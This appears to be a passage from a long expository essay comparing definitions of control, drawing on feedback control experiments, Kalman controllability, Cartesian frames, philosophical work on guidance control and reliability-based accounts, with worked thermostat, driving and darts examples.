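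People produced the same pattern in Powers's experiments, where a subject used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen while a computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. The subject could see the disturbance only through the bar's movement. Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 per cent of the full scale. The correlation between the handle's position and the bar's was normally below 0.1, while the correlation between the handle's position and the disturbance was above 0.99.

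Under good feedback control, a strong influence may not show up as a correlation. In a house with good central heating, the indoor temperature hardly varies, while fuel use rises and falls with the weather. The boiler has a great deal of influence in the counterfactual sense, since the house would have been freezing in January if it had been off. But because the boiler always supplies roughly the heat needed to offset the weather, this influence doesn't appear in the correlation between fuel use and indoor temperature. An analyst with only these data might wrongly conclude that the boiler has no influence on the indoor temperature and that cold weather acts directly on the boiler.

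Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume "Faithfulness", which Kennaway sums up as no causation without correlation. The usual defence is that separate causal effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly, but the purpose of a control system is to make them cancel, and collecting more data does not remove the cancellation. Missing data make the problem worse. When Kennaway assumed that an observer could measure only the sources of 90 per cent of the disturbance's variance, the sum of the action and the measured disturbance had a correlation of 0.13 with the variable, compared with exactly 1 under complete measurement.

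Experiments help, but the experimenter has to change the right thing. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a room thermostat, which senses the extra warmth and reduces the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles. Disconnecting the thermostat and varying the boiler's output directly would immediately show the boiler's influence on the room's temperature.

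Kennaway's results come from simulations, and he left open how much the problem affects real data from fields such as genetics and brain imaging. The pattern also changes when disturbances are too fast for the controller to correct. It is a mistake to infer a lack of influence from a lack of correlation, and the error is worst where control is good.

Even a strong correlation can mislead. Powers changed the link between the handle and the bar so that equal movements of the handle no longer moved the bar by equal amounts. The relation between the disturbance and the handle changed to match, and most subjects noticed nothing. An experimenter who plotted the handle's position against the disturbance would have mistaken a property of the apparatus for a law of human behaviour.

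Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its food supply at 2 pellets a minute and must press 10 times for each pellet, so it presses 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the rat presses 10 times a minute, and if the experimenter adds 2, it stops. The rat presses less because it is controlling its food supply, and free pellets leave it fewer to earn. According to Powers, experiments had confirmed that pressing stops when free food reaches about the rate the rat maintains.

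### The test for the controlled variable

Disturbances have little effect on a controlled variable, and Powers used this to test what an organism controls. The experimenter guesses at a variable and applies a disturbance that should move it. If the variable moves as much as physics predicts, nothing is controlling it. If it moves much less, something is probably opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for an action that changes in a way that would oppose it. Finally, the experimenter stops the organism from sensing the variable. If the variable then drifts, sensing it was part of how the organism controlled it.

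In one experiment, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the subject to choose any bar and hold it steady. To identify the chosen bar, he compared how much each bar varied with how much it would be expected to vary given the movements of the handle and the disturbance. His measure is zero when the two match and negative when the bar is steadier than expected. The chosen bar typically scored between -4 and -9. The others scored between -1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 over ten minutes. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the subject's control of it, while covering the others made no difference.

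This is the best evidence that control differs in kind from influence. The subject influenced all four bars equally but controlled only one. Larger handle movements would not have given the subject control of the other three, because the movements corrected for the disturbance to the controlled bar and acted as noise on the others.

The threshold definition can also describe this case if we distinguish having the ability to control something from exercising it. The subject could have held any one of the bars, and so had the ability to control each, but not all at once, because the handle moved in only one dimension. The test detects which of these abilities the subject was exercising. It would not detect the instructor's control in the Dutch driving test, because the instructor had nothing to correct while the drive went well.

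The test can also reveal variables that an observer would not think to measure. When Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, most eventually found one, such as the difference in height between two bars. Both bars then moved up and down together, so an observer who tested each bar separately would have concluded that the subject was controlling nothing.

### Two controllers and one variable

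On LessWrong, plex applies a similar idea to relations between people, using "control" for influence that continues even when the other person pushes back. Someone who suggests dinner but drops the idea when a friend looks reluctant has some influence on the evening, while someone who meets every refusal with a new argument is trying to control it. In terms of the feedback loop, the second person has a reference value and acts more strongly as the gap between it and the actual situation grows. This persistence is a good sign that someone is trying to control the situation, but the attempt may fail if the friend still chooses to stay at home.

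When both sides behave like this, each becomes a disturbance to the other. Suppose a heater set to 24 °C and a cooler set to 18 °C are in the same room, which would be at 21 °C without them. Each follows the simple loop with a gain of 9. The temperature T then satisfies

T = 21 + 9(18 - T) + 9(24 - T)

The solution is 21 °C. The cooler lowers the temperature by 27 °C and the heater raises it by 27 °C, so the room is as warm as it would be with both off. Yet each has a strong influence, since the room would be at 23.7 °C without the cooler and at 18.3 °C without the heater. If each owner wants the temperature within 1 °C of their setting, either appliance alone would keep it there for its owner, but with both running, both owners are dissatisfied.

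Raising both gains to 99 would increase the heating and cooling to 297 °C each, far beyond any real appliance, and the temperature would still be 21 °C. If only the heater's gain rises to 99, the room settles at about 23.5 °C and the heater's owner gets control. The cooler then lowers the temperature by only half a degree, but it forces the heater to supply about 52 °C of warming instead of 3. A device can therefore have little influence on the temperature while greatly increasing the heating needed to maintain it.

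The conflict can also make the test for the controlled variable misleading. Colder weather that would otherwise lower the room's temperature by 10 °C lowers it by only about half a degree when the two equal appliances are running. An experimenter would see a variable that resists disturbances and might conclude that a single controller was set to 21 °C, although neither appliance is.

In *Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead*, plex argues that people who try to hold one variable at different values tend to fall into an escalating tug-of-war of this sort. They also stop listening, because anything the other side says could be an attempt to move them. In a quarrel over dirty dishes, one person may demand that the other wash them and refuse to hear why they are still in the sink. The post recommends "opening", which means relaxing control long enough to learn what the other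 person cares about. It argues from examples and does not claim to offer proof. The arithmetic supports the claim about escalation, at least when neither side changes its reference value, but the claim about listening depends on psychology that the loop leaves out.

### Keeping to a region without sensing

Insulation is a difficulty for the feedback view. A person who wants to store wine can line a cellar thickly enough to keep its temperature within a few degrees all year, even though the lining does not sense temperature. Under the threshold definition, this person has control, as does the owner of the stuck heater in a mild climate.

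Engineers accept that such methods work. In CSGnet's *Defining control* (1995), an email discussion, Powers quoted a textbook by Ogata in which feedback control deals only with unpredictable disturbances. If a disturbance is known beforehand, the designer can build in compensation for it, and no measurement is needed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* also notes that engineers can always, at least in concept, reduce the effect of disturbances without feedback, though feedback is often more practical.

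A feedback theorist can reply that the lining and the heater, like the ice in the slate, produce the effect, but the controller is the person who chose them. The reply works if the owner checks the temperature from time to time and would change the arrangement if it failed, since the owner then completes the loop. It works less well if the owner calculated the right thickness from weather records, installed the lining and never came back. The calculation used a wanted value and a forecast, but nobody sensed the result.

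Another reply is that control without sensing is fragile. Kennaway holds that no control is possible without sensing the variable itself, because every disturbance that the designer missed affects it unopposed. In his simulation, a device that ignored the variable but perfectly cancelled the measured part of the disturbance, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, would still leave the variable varying about a third as much as it would with no correction. The feedback controller, which measured none of the disturbance, reduced the variation to less than a twentieth of its uncorrected level. Even so, a third may be small enough if the preferred region is wide. Kennaway's figures show that feedback is usually much better, but not that control is impossible without it.

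Feedback does not guarantee that the situation stays in the preferred region either. A thermostat with a candle burning beside it keeps its own temperature at the set point while the rest of the room gets cold. It controls the temperature it senses, as Powers's theory predicts, but the people in the room want the room's temperature controlled.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "control". In the CSGnet discussion, Powers suggested that calling his concept "negative feedback control" would be enough to distinguish it from other meanings. With that label, both sides can agree that the owner of the stuck heater has control, though not negative feedback control. They can also agree that feedback, or at least some measurement of the disturbance, is needed when the weather varies unpredictably by more than the width of the preferred region.

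Suppose two cabins are equally comfortable in the expected weather, but one has a heater stuck on one setting and the other has a thermostat. If someone leaves a window open, the stuck heater keeps producing the same heat and its cabin gets cold. The thermostat turns up the heating in the other cabin, which stays warm as long as the heater has power to spare.

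## Control as the power to bring about any state one chooses

Suppose the thermostat in a cabin has no dial. The factory set it to 20 °C, and the cabin stays within a degree of that all winter, but the owner cannot raise the temperature to 24 °C for a sick guest. Under the threshold definition, the owner controls whether the cabin is between 18 and 22 °C. On a more demanding view, this is not enough for control, because a controller must be able to bring about any state it chooses.

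### Wants and the normal range

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines control as follows: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in. If A wants B in a state that B is capable of, but A has no way of putting it there, then to that extent A does not control B. The owner with no dial can have only one temperature out of many, and so has little control.

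The reference to wants separates control from causation, since an avalanche can cause things but has no wants. Dennett uses a related point against the fear that, if determinism is true, the past controls us. He compares the past to engineers whose spacecraft has travelled out of their reach. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still falls on the craft, so a causal link remains, but the engineers get no feedback from the craft and can no longer steer it. Dennett (2019) again distinguished causation from control, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but, unlike the pilot of a radio-controlled plane, cannot redirect it in flight.

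Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, notes that writers often associate control with a goal, a set-point or a "normal range", and that some define it in terms of desires. But he argues that a biologist can call a set-point the "goal" of a feedback system and still explain the system mechanically, by its disposition to move towards that point. If a set-point counts as a want, Dennett's definition has the odd result that the thermostat fully controls the cabin's temperature while its owner hardly does, because the thermostat only ever "wants" 20 °C and always gets it.

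The definition covers only states within a thing's normal range, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. The range is not always obvious. A skid that would be a failure for a commuter can be a technique for a rally driver. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding which states count, much as applying the threshold definition requires specifying the preferred region.

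The two definitions often describe the same facts. The owner with no dial controls *whether* the cabin is comfortable but not *the temperature*, because controlling the temperature would require being able to choose among temperatures. Ashby also uses "control" to mean this ability to choose. The demanding view fits how people talk about controlling a variable, and the threshold definition fits how they talk about keeping something under control.

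### Kalman's controllability

Control theory has an exact version of the demanding view, called controllability. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, credits the concept to Kalman. It applies most simply to linear systems, which follow the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the matrix B describes how the input changes it. The system is controllable if some input can steer it from any initial state to any final state in a finite time. This is the case if and only if the matrix

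[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. The later columns are directions that the input reaches indirectly, through the system's own motion.

For a trolley on a straight track, the state is its position and speed (n = 2) and the input is its acceleration. The input changes only the speed directly, so B is (0, 1). But speed changes position, so AB is (1, 0). These directions are independent, so the rank is 2. The driver can therefore bring the trolley to any position at any speed with a single lever for accelerating and braking.

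A system can fail the test even when the input affects every part of it. In an example from Stanford lecture notes, two variables swap values at each step, and the input then adds the same amount to both. B and AB are both (1, 1), so the rank is only 1. If the two variables start out equal, the input can raise or lower both but can never make them differ, just as a single valve that heats two identical rooms equally cannot make one warmer than the other.

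The rank condition does not measure strength, as a case with one variable shows. Let x be the number of degrees by which a cabin is warmer than the air outside, and let u be the heater's power in kilowatts. Suppose that

dx/dt = -0.5x + 2.5u

with time in hours. A constant input of 1 kW eventually makes the cabin 5 °C warmer than the air outside, as in the earlier examples. With one variable, the matrix is just the number 2.5, and its rank is 1 because it is not zero. Now suppose that all but a thousandth of the heat escapes up the chimney, so that 2.5 becomes 0.0025. The rank is still 1 and the system still passes. But keeping the cabin 28 °C warmer than the air outside now takes 5,600 kW instead of 5.6.

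The heater counts as controllable because, as Klamka points out, the definition puts no constraints on the input, so the input can be negative, which here would mean cooling. In an example from *Classical controllability*, dx/dt = u and u must be between 0 and 1, so x can never decrease and no input will take it from 1 to 0. Without those limits, the same system would be controllable.

Engineers can also account for how strong the influence is. An overview from the IEEE, an engineering association, describes an alternative test based on the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the influence of the inputs over a period. The Gramian also gives the least "energy" needed to reach a state, where energy means the square of the input added up over time. The heater with the leaky chimney needs a thousand times the input, so it needs a million times the energy.

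When the input has a limit, *Controllability of generalised dynamical systems with constrained control* adds the condition that no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. With one variable, this means that the system must not move away from zero without input. For example, if dx/dt = 0.5x + u and u must be between -10 and 10, once x exceeds 20 it keeps growing whatever the controller does. Meeting both conditions means that a controller with a limited input can bring the system back to rest from any state, but not that it can reach every state. A unit that could heat or cool the cabin with up to 2 kW would meet both conditions, yet it could never move the temperature more than 10 °C from the outside temperature.

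Controllability also concerns reaching a state rather than staying in it. Its definition does not specify the path to that state, as Klamka notes, or mention disturbances. So a system can be controllable in Kalman's sense even when nobody can keep it in the preferred region, as with the leaky chimney and any heater of ordinary size. Conversely, the adjustable 5.6 kW heater keeps the cabin comfortable in all the expected weather but cannot produce every state, because it cannot cool the cabin below the outside temperature.

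### Ensuring and preventing

Cartesian frames are another formal version of the demanding view. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting outcome in each cell. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses these tables to define three abilities. An agent can *ensure* a set of outcomes if at least one row lies entirely inside the set. It can *prevent* the set if at least one row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* the set if it can do both.

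*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives an example in which someone has some of these abilities but not others. A driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The highway always gets her there on time. The seaside road makes her late in rain and gives her a good view only in sun. She can ensure that she arrives on time by taking the highway, but she cannot ensure that she is late. Assuming the highway has no view, she can prevent a good view but cannot ensure one. She therefore controls neither her punctuality nor the view, although her choice can affect both.

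Influence can exist without either ability. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* considers someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. Suppose this person wants to have the umbrella if it rains and not otherwise:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | wanted | unwanted |
| No umbrella | unwanted | wanted |

The person's choice changes the outcome in both columns, so by the counterfactual test they have as much influence as anyone could have over a yes-or-no outcome. But each row contains both wanted and unwanted outcomes, so the person can neither ensure nor prevent the wanted result.

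If the person looks out of the window first, they can follow two more policies, carrying the umbrella only in rain or carrying it only in sun. The first gives the wanted outcome in both columns and the second gives the unwanted one in both, so the person now controls the result. The umbrella has the same effect as before, and the person has gained only the information needed to match the action to the weather.

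*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that an agent cannot observe what it controls. This is consistent with the feedback view, on which a controller has to sense the variable it controls, because the theorem uses "observe" in a special sense. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it could follow one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Someone who could settle whether a window is open at noon could not also follow the rule "if it is open at noon, make it closed at noon". A thermostat avoids this contradiction because it senses the temperature now and changes it a little later.

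Under Garrabrant's definition, even a very unlikely event can remove all of an agent's control. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, and every row now contains the meteor. The agent cannot prevent any set that includes the meteor or ensure any set that excludes it, so it controls nothing. The framework has an operation for assuming there is no meteor, which restores the agent's control. The threshold definition gets a similar result by specifying the disturbances, and it can also use probabilities. If it rains on nine days in ten, someone who always carries an umbrella gets the wanted outcome 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for someone who never does. This counts as control under the threshold definition if the required reliability is 90 per cent, but not under Garrabrant's.

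The requirement that the agent be able to prevent the outcome is harder to assess. Suppose a speed limiter keeps a lorry below 90 kilometres an hour when its driver would often go faster. The limiter can ensure that the lorry stays below 90 but cannot make it exceed 90, so this counts as control under the threshold definition but not under Garrabrant's. Some logicians use an intermediate standard. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* describes two operators from "stit" logic, a logic of agents' choices whose name abbreviates "seeing to it that". The Chellas operator expresses an ability to ensure that something is true whatever other agents choose. The deliberative operator adds the condition that the outcome was not bound to happen anyway. The limiter meets this condition because the lorry might go faster without the limiter. Like the baseline clause, the condition rules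 out control over the sunrise without requiring that the agent be able to prevent the outcome.

### The driving instructor

Philosophers who write about moral responsibility have challenged the idea that control requires the power to do otherwise. John Martin Fischer notes in *Responsibility and Control* that most philosophers have thought people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer rejects this view, and in later work he distinguishes two kinds of control. An agent has *guidance control* over a car if they actually guide it in the right sort of way, and *regulative control* if they also have the power to guide it differently.

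Fischer's example is a learner in a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right and steers the car that way. The instructor is happy with this and does nothing. If the learner had started to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and made the car turn right. So she guides the car to the right but has no power to make it go anywhere else, which Fischer calls having guidance control without regulative control.

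The case is structured like the "Frankfurt-type" examples, named after Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to intervene but never needs to. In *Moral Responsibility and Control* (1992), Mark Ravizza uses such examples to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative. On this "actual-sequence" view, responsibility depends on what people do and how they come to do it. The process that leads to the action should respond to reasons. The learner would slow down if a child ran out, whereas someone having a seizure at the wheel would not. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this idea to cars that either a human or an automated system can drive, such as Teslas with Autopilot, and try to turn it into design requirements.

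The example also seems to refute the idea that control is a kind of influence. The learner steers the car, but it would have turned right whatever she did. The instructor makes sure it turns right but does nothing that could influence it.

The instructor is the easier of the two to explain, because influence can belong to a whole policy as well as to the acts someone performs. In a Cartesian frame, a row can be a policy:

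| Instructor's policy | Learner steers well | Learner steers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | right turn | wrong way |
| Intervene if necessary | right turn | right turn |
| Always steer the wrong way | wrong way | wrong way |

The first two policies lead to the same behaviour whenever the learner steers well, but they differ in what would happen if she didn't. Suppose she goes wrong on one turn in twenty and the instructor corrects 98 per cent of these mistakes. The car then goes the right way on 99.9 per cent of turns, compared with 95 per cent if the instructor never intervenes. If the required reliability is 99 per cent, the instructor controls the car's direction even during a lesson that needs no corrections. An instructor who can always override the learner, as in the third row, can also prevent the right turn, and so has control under Garrabrant's definition too.

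This reply doesn't work as well for the learner. Given the instructor's policy, all her policies lead to a right turn, so she has practically no influence over the direction of the car. She does influence how smoothly it turns and whether the instructor has to act. She also has an ability that would give her control of the direction if the instructor were not there. But Fischer claims that she has a kind of control over this very turn, with the instructor beside her.

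*Causation As Influence* offers a partial explanation. Lewis discusses cases in which one cause preempts another that was ready to produce the same effect. In some of these cases, the effect depends on an intermediate event, which depends on the preempting cause. Suppose the instructor sees the learner begin the turn correctly and looks away. From then on, the turn depends on how the learner holds the wheel, which depends on her earlier decision to turn, so a chain of dependence connects her decision to the turn. If the instructor watches until the end, the turn never comes to depend on how the learner holds the wheel. Lewis concedes that this kind of solution does not work in every case.

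So the learner can cause the turn without making a difference to whether it happens. Guidance control concerns how an outcome comes about, which matters when we want to know who deserves praise or blame for it. The threshold definition concerns what keeps the situation in the preferred region, which here is the instructor's presence, since it ensures that the car would turn right even without the learner's help.

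### Two controllers, either of which would be enough

Redundant controllers raise the same problem symmetrically. Suppose a cabin has two heaters with separate owners, and either heater alone could keep it comfortable. If one owner did nothing, the other's heater would still keep the cabin comfortable. The baseline clause therefore seems to imply that neither owner controls whether the cabin is comfortable, even though the heaters keep it comfortable every day.

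Garrabrant's definition gives the same result. Each owner can ensure that the cabin is comfortable by running a heater, but neither can prevent it from being comfortable, because the other might run theirs. Together they can ensure it or prevent it, because they can agree to switch both heaters off. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines an operation, the tensor, that combines two agents into one that can do whatever the two could do as a team. The pair also has control under the threshold definition, because the cabin would be cold if both owners did nothing.

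Each owner can have individual control too if the heaters sometimes fail. Suppose each heater works on 95 per cent of days, independently of the other, so that at least one works on 99.75 per cent of days. If the required reliability is 90 per cent, either heater is enough, so neither owner makes the difference between control and no control. If the requirement is 99 per cent, one heater is not enough but two are, so each owner meets the definition, given that the other keeps a heater running.

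A stricter standard gives more people control because it can make a backup necessary. A second engine on an aircraft, for example, is superfluous only to someone who thinks one engine is reliable enough. As with the instructor, each owner's influence lies in what the policy would do if the other heater failed, even though on most days it doesn't have to do anything.

One redundant controller can have more control than another. Lewis considers a sergeant and a major who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance, and they would still have advanced if either officer had been silent. But they have to obey the senior officer when orders conflict, so they would have taken cover if the major had ordered it, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Dennett's definition explains the difference well, because only the major can get the soldiers to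 do whatever the major wants while the major is giving orders.

### Control through another's choice

The major controls the soldiers' movements through the soldiers' own decisions to obey. Lorini and Sartor, in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, extend stit logic to cover such cases by adding operators for how one agent's choices affect the *rational* choices of another. Sartor and Lorini (2021), in *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*, use this approach to work out when influence over autonomous agents leads to control over whether their actions promote or harm some value. They then define causal and normative responsibility for what another agent does.

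The restriction to rational choices can determine whether someone has control. Suppose an employer wants a chauffeur to take the ring road, but the chauffeur prefers the old road and would need more than £3 to change his mind. The employer can offer him a £4 bonus for doing so. If the chauffeur might do anything, the employer can't ensure either route, because the chauffeur could turn down the bonus or take the ring road without one. If the chauffeur always takes the option he values more, the employer can ensure the ring road by offering the bonus and prevent it by not offering one. The employer then controls the route, even though the chauffeur chooses freely and does all the driving.

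On the AI Alignment Forum, tsvibt (2022) calls this the transmission of control, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The employer decides where the car goes by influencing how the chauffeur steers it. Sartor and Lorini's analysis covers both human and artificial agents, so the chauffeur could also be an automated system that responds to incentives.

This kind of control also has a threshold. A £2 bonus makes the ring road more attractive, but not enough to change the chauffeur's choice. If the employer doesn't know how strongly the chauffeur prefers the old road, and the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £6, a £2 bonus has a one in three chance of working and a £4 bonus has a two in three chance. For a 90 per cent chance, the employer has to offer £5.40. Even then, the employer's control depends on the chauffeur's control of the car. If the car skids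 on ice and the chauffeur can't steer it, no bonus will keep it on the ring road.

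## Control as reliable achievement of an aim

Some writers define control by how reliably an agent achieves its aim. An employer who wants the chauffeur to take the ring road, for example, succeeds nine times in ten by offering £5.40. These writers also ask how the success came about, since people sometimes get what they intended by luck, or because their intention set off a freak chain of events.

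### Success across a set of circumstances

Shepherd starts from intentions, which contain plans. A basketball player's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge and follow through. Agents exercise control by making their behaviour match their plans, and a closer match means more control. Suppose Becky wants the ball to drop through the hoop without touching anything. She has still exercised a good deal of control if it hits the rim and the backboard before going in, but much less if it misses the rim altogether.

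A close match on one occasion may be luck, as it was when Frankie hit his home run. Shepherd's test is whether the agent could do it again in slightly different circumstances. An agent's degree of control is its success rate across many such circumstances, in all of which it has the same intention and tries to carry it out. These circumstances are hypothetical, so people can have control on a first attempt, provided they would usually succeed in similar conditions.

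The success rate depends on which circumstances are in the set. For example, a darts player might hit a chosen sector of the board with 9 throws out of 10 in still air but 3 out of 10 in wind.

| Share of throws made in wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One in six | 80% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 30% |

The player's skill is the same in every row. If the required reliability is 80 per cent, she controls where the dart lands as long as no more than one throw in six is made in wind.

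Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, compares choosing the set of cases to building a causal model of the agent and its surroundings. The set should be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result. Whoever chooses it should say which factors stay fixed and which vary, and sometimes how far they vary and how probable each value is. In the darts example, the wind varies with the probabilities in the left-hand column, while the distance to the board and the weight of the darts stay fixed. The choice also depends on what we want to know. For example, a captain picking a team for an indoor match needs only the figure for still air.

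The earlier article divides circumstances in two ways. "Hot" control is success despite desires or fears that interfere with the intention, and "cold" control is success without them. Nic, for example, makes 91 per cent of his free throws but misses the one that would have saved the game, in front of a screaming crowd and after three misses in a row. He tries as hard as anyone could but cannot calm his nerves. "Narrow" control is success when only the agent's own condition varies, such as attention or tiredness. "Wide" control is success when the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player who throws well in his own pub may do badly in other pubs, while a professional does well in all of them.

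Shepherd resists combining all these figures into a single measure of how much control someone has. An agent might succeed at a rate of 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, and an average would hide the reasons for the differences. Suppose a second darts player hits the sector with 6 throws out of 10 whatever the weather. If half of all throws are in wind, both players have a success rate of 60 per cent, but the first would do better with shelter from the wind, while the second would need practice to improve. There may be no single answer to which of them has more control.

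This flexibility is also a weakness. Shepherd requires only that the choice of circumstances be fruitful, which rules out a set of two cases but allows many others, so a player who boasts of never missing may be right about some set of circumstances. The threshold definition has the same weakness until someone specifies the disturbances. It also applies to a period, whereas Shepherd's rate applies to each attempt.

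### Luck and deviant causes

Donald Davidson described a man who tries to kill someone by shooting at him but misses. The noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death. In a case from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. In both cases an intention causes the intended result in the wrong way. Philosophers call this deviant causation, and they have found it hard to say what makes the way wrong without saying that the agent was not in control.

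Shepherd uses success rates to avoid this circle. A success counts as an exercise of control only if the agent would do about as well often enough in similar circumstances, and only if the way the success came about works often enough. Suppose a golfer's ball bounces off a tree and lands in the middle of the fairway. Even if she hits the fairway with most of her shots, balls that strike trees seldom land there, so her control does not explain this success. Jones fails the test too, because shooting wide and relying on pigs would rarely kill anyone.

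The similar circumstances have to resemble the actual case in every respect that matters. Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Tormund usually does badly when anxious and well when rested, so the same success could look deviant if we hold only his anxiety fixed, or normal if we hold only his rest fixed. To judge it, we have to hold both fixed and vary the other circumstances.

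Random variation can make single attempts differ in result even when the agent exercised the same control in each. Dwight makes half of his free throws. If he makes one and misses the next only because of noise, Shepherd holds that Dwight exercised the same control in both.

An agent's confidence is separate from its success rate. Shepherd and Carter (2022) discuss Davidson's example of a writer who presses hard to make ten legible carbon copies but has no confidence that it is working. Davidson thought that if the copies were coming out, the writer was producing them intentionally. Some critics reply that the success is too lucky to be intentional. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, take up the idea that control rules out accidental success and ask what feature of control does so. If we judge control by success rates, a writer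 whose pressure marks the tenth sheet nine times in ten has a high degree of control despite the doubts. If it marks the tenth sheet only once in ten, the writer was lucky when it did, even if they were confident.

### Kelley's three conditions

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley tries to explain how a wink differs from a twitch of the eye. Kelley argues that people control their own actions, and that three conditions are required to control a movement, whether one's own or something else's.

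The aim condition requires the controller to represent the movement as something to bring about. Someone who accidentally knocks the steering wheel while waving to a friend influences the wheel but does not control it. The aim need not be conscious, but it must belong to the controller and not just to some part of it. Kelley also counts side effects that an agent foresees but does not intend as aims, so aims in this sense include more than the wants that determine a preferred region.

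The modal condition is that the success is no accident, and Kelley allows two ways of meeting it. One basketball player can make an ordinary free throw when she is tired, cold or outdoors, so she would still succeed if the circumstances were different. Another can make it only in very precise conditions, but in those conditions she can drop it straight in or bounce it off the backboard, depending on her aim. Shepherd's success rates measure the first kind of control. The second kind is closer to Dennett's, since the player can choose among several results.

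The explanatory condition is that the agent's aim helps explain why the success was no accident. The rest of the explanation must lie mostly in the agent's body and mind, or in something the agent uses as a means.

Suppose a driver intends to turn the wheel to the left, and at that moment a gust of wind turns it. The success is a fluke, so it fails the modal condition. Now suppose that a strong wind always turns the wheel at this bend. The result is no longer a fluke, but it still fails the explanatory condition, because the wind would have turned the wheel whatever the driver intended. Kelley makes the same point with the example of a person who hears their stomach gurgle and forms the aim of digesting lunch. They will almost certainly succeed, but the aim contributes nothing to the digestion.

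An agent's aim can also contribute to an outcome without giving the agent control over it. Kelley imagines a patient who intends to kick. A mind-reading doctor notices the intention and taps the patient's knee with a hammer, and would have managed this despite many obstacles. The patient's intention partly explains the kick, but the doctor explains most of it, and the patient is not using the doctor as a means. Kelley therefore holds that only the doctor controls the kick. If the patient knew about the doctor and were relying on the tap, both would control the kick, in different ways and to different degrees.

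The threshold definition gives a similar result if the patient's leg is numb and only the doctor can make it move. A patient who doesn't know about the doctor cannot identify "intend to kick" as a way to move the leg, just as the thief cannot identify the lock's combination. That policy becomes available once the patient knows about the doctor.

Davidson's climber is a harder case. He intends to drop his climbing partner, and the intention upsets him so much that his hands shake and he drops his partner. The intention explains the fall, and the whole causal chain runs through the climber's own body and mind. Kelley accepts that the climber had some control over the fall, because he would have been just as nervous in a range of similar situations, so the fall was not a complete fluke. But he had very little control, and not the kind that intentional action requires. Whether it was enough for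 an action of any kind depends on where we set the threshold of sufficient control. Readers who find this too generous can demand "the right sort of facts" about the climber's body and mind, but they then have to specify those facts.

Shepherd would classify the fall as deviant, at least if shaking hands seldom give this climber what he intends. That classification is less certain for a climber whose hands shake every time he has such an intention and who always lets go. Because this is how he normally achieves his goal, he seems to exercise control with respect to that goal as Shepherd's conditions are worded, though not with respect to a plan that included calmly opening his hand.

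Before the shaking starts, the climber can hold on or let go as he likes, so he has the ability to control whether his partner falls. The threshold definition describes that ability but little of how the fall happened. To tell whether he exercised the ability when his partner fell, we need an account of how an intention leads to a result, which Kelley and Shepherd try to provide.

The accounts also differ over obstacles that never actually interfere. Suppose someone raises an arm while an unseen intervener is ready to stop it if the situation or the aim is even slightly different. Kelley holds that this person still has enough control for the movement to be an action, because we should also ask what would happen without the intervener. Under the threshold definition, the intervener is one of the disturbances, so the person does not control whether the arm goes up if conditions normally vary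 enough to make the intervener act.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set and get goals". The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and the agent must achieve them reliably. They argue that control is less about power over particular things than about doing what one wants. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

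A goal is a foregone conclusion if inaction would reliably achieve it, as with the sunrise. Winning the lottery, by contrast, is physically possible and takes some action, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and draws one winner. Buying one ticket raises a person's chance of winning from zero to one in a million. This is influence, but it is nowhere near control, and it also falls far short of any ordinary reliability level under the threshold definition. Someone who bought 950,000 tickets would have a 95 per cent chance of winning and might count as controlling the result, at ruinous expense.

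Faster-than-light travel is not a plausible goal for anyone, but plausibility can change with time and resources. Chin and colleagues point out that sending a person to the Moon was implausible for most of history but very plausible by the mid-twentieth century. They let context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and some goals, such as making good art or policies that voters like, have no natural numerical standard. This flexibility is reasonable in a definition meant to cover governments and schoolteachers as well as machines, but it means that two people can agree on everything a government has done and still disagree about whether it is in control.

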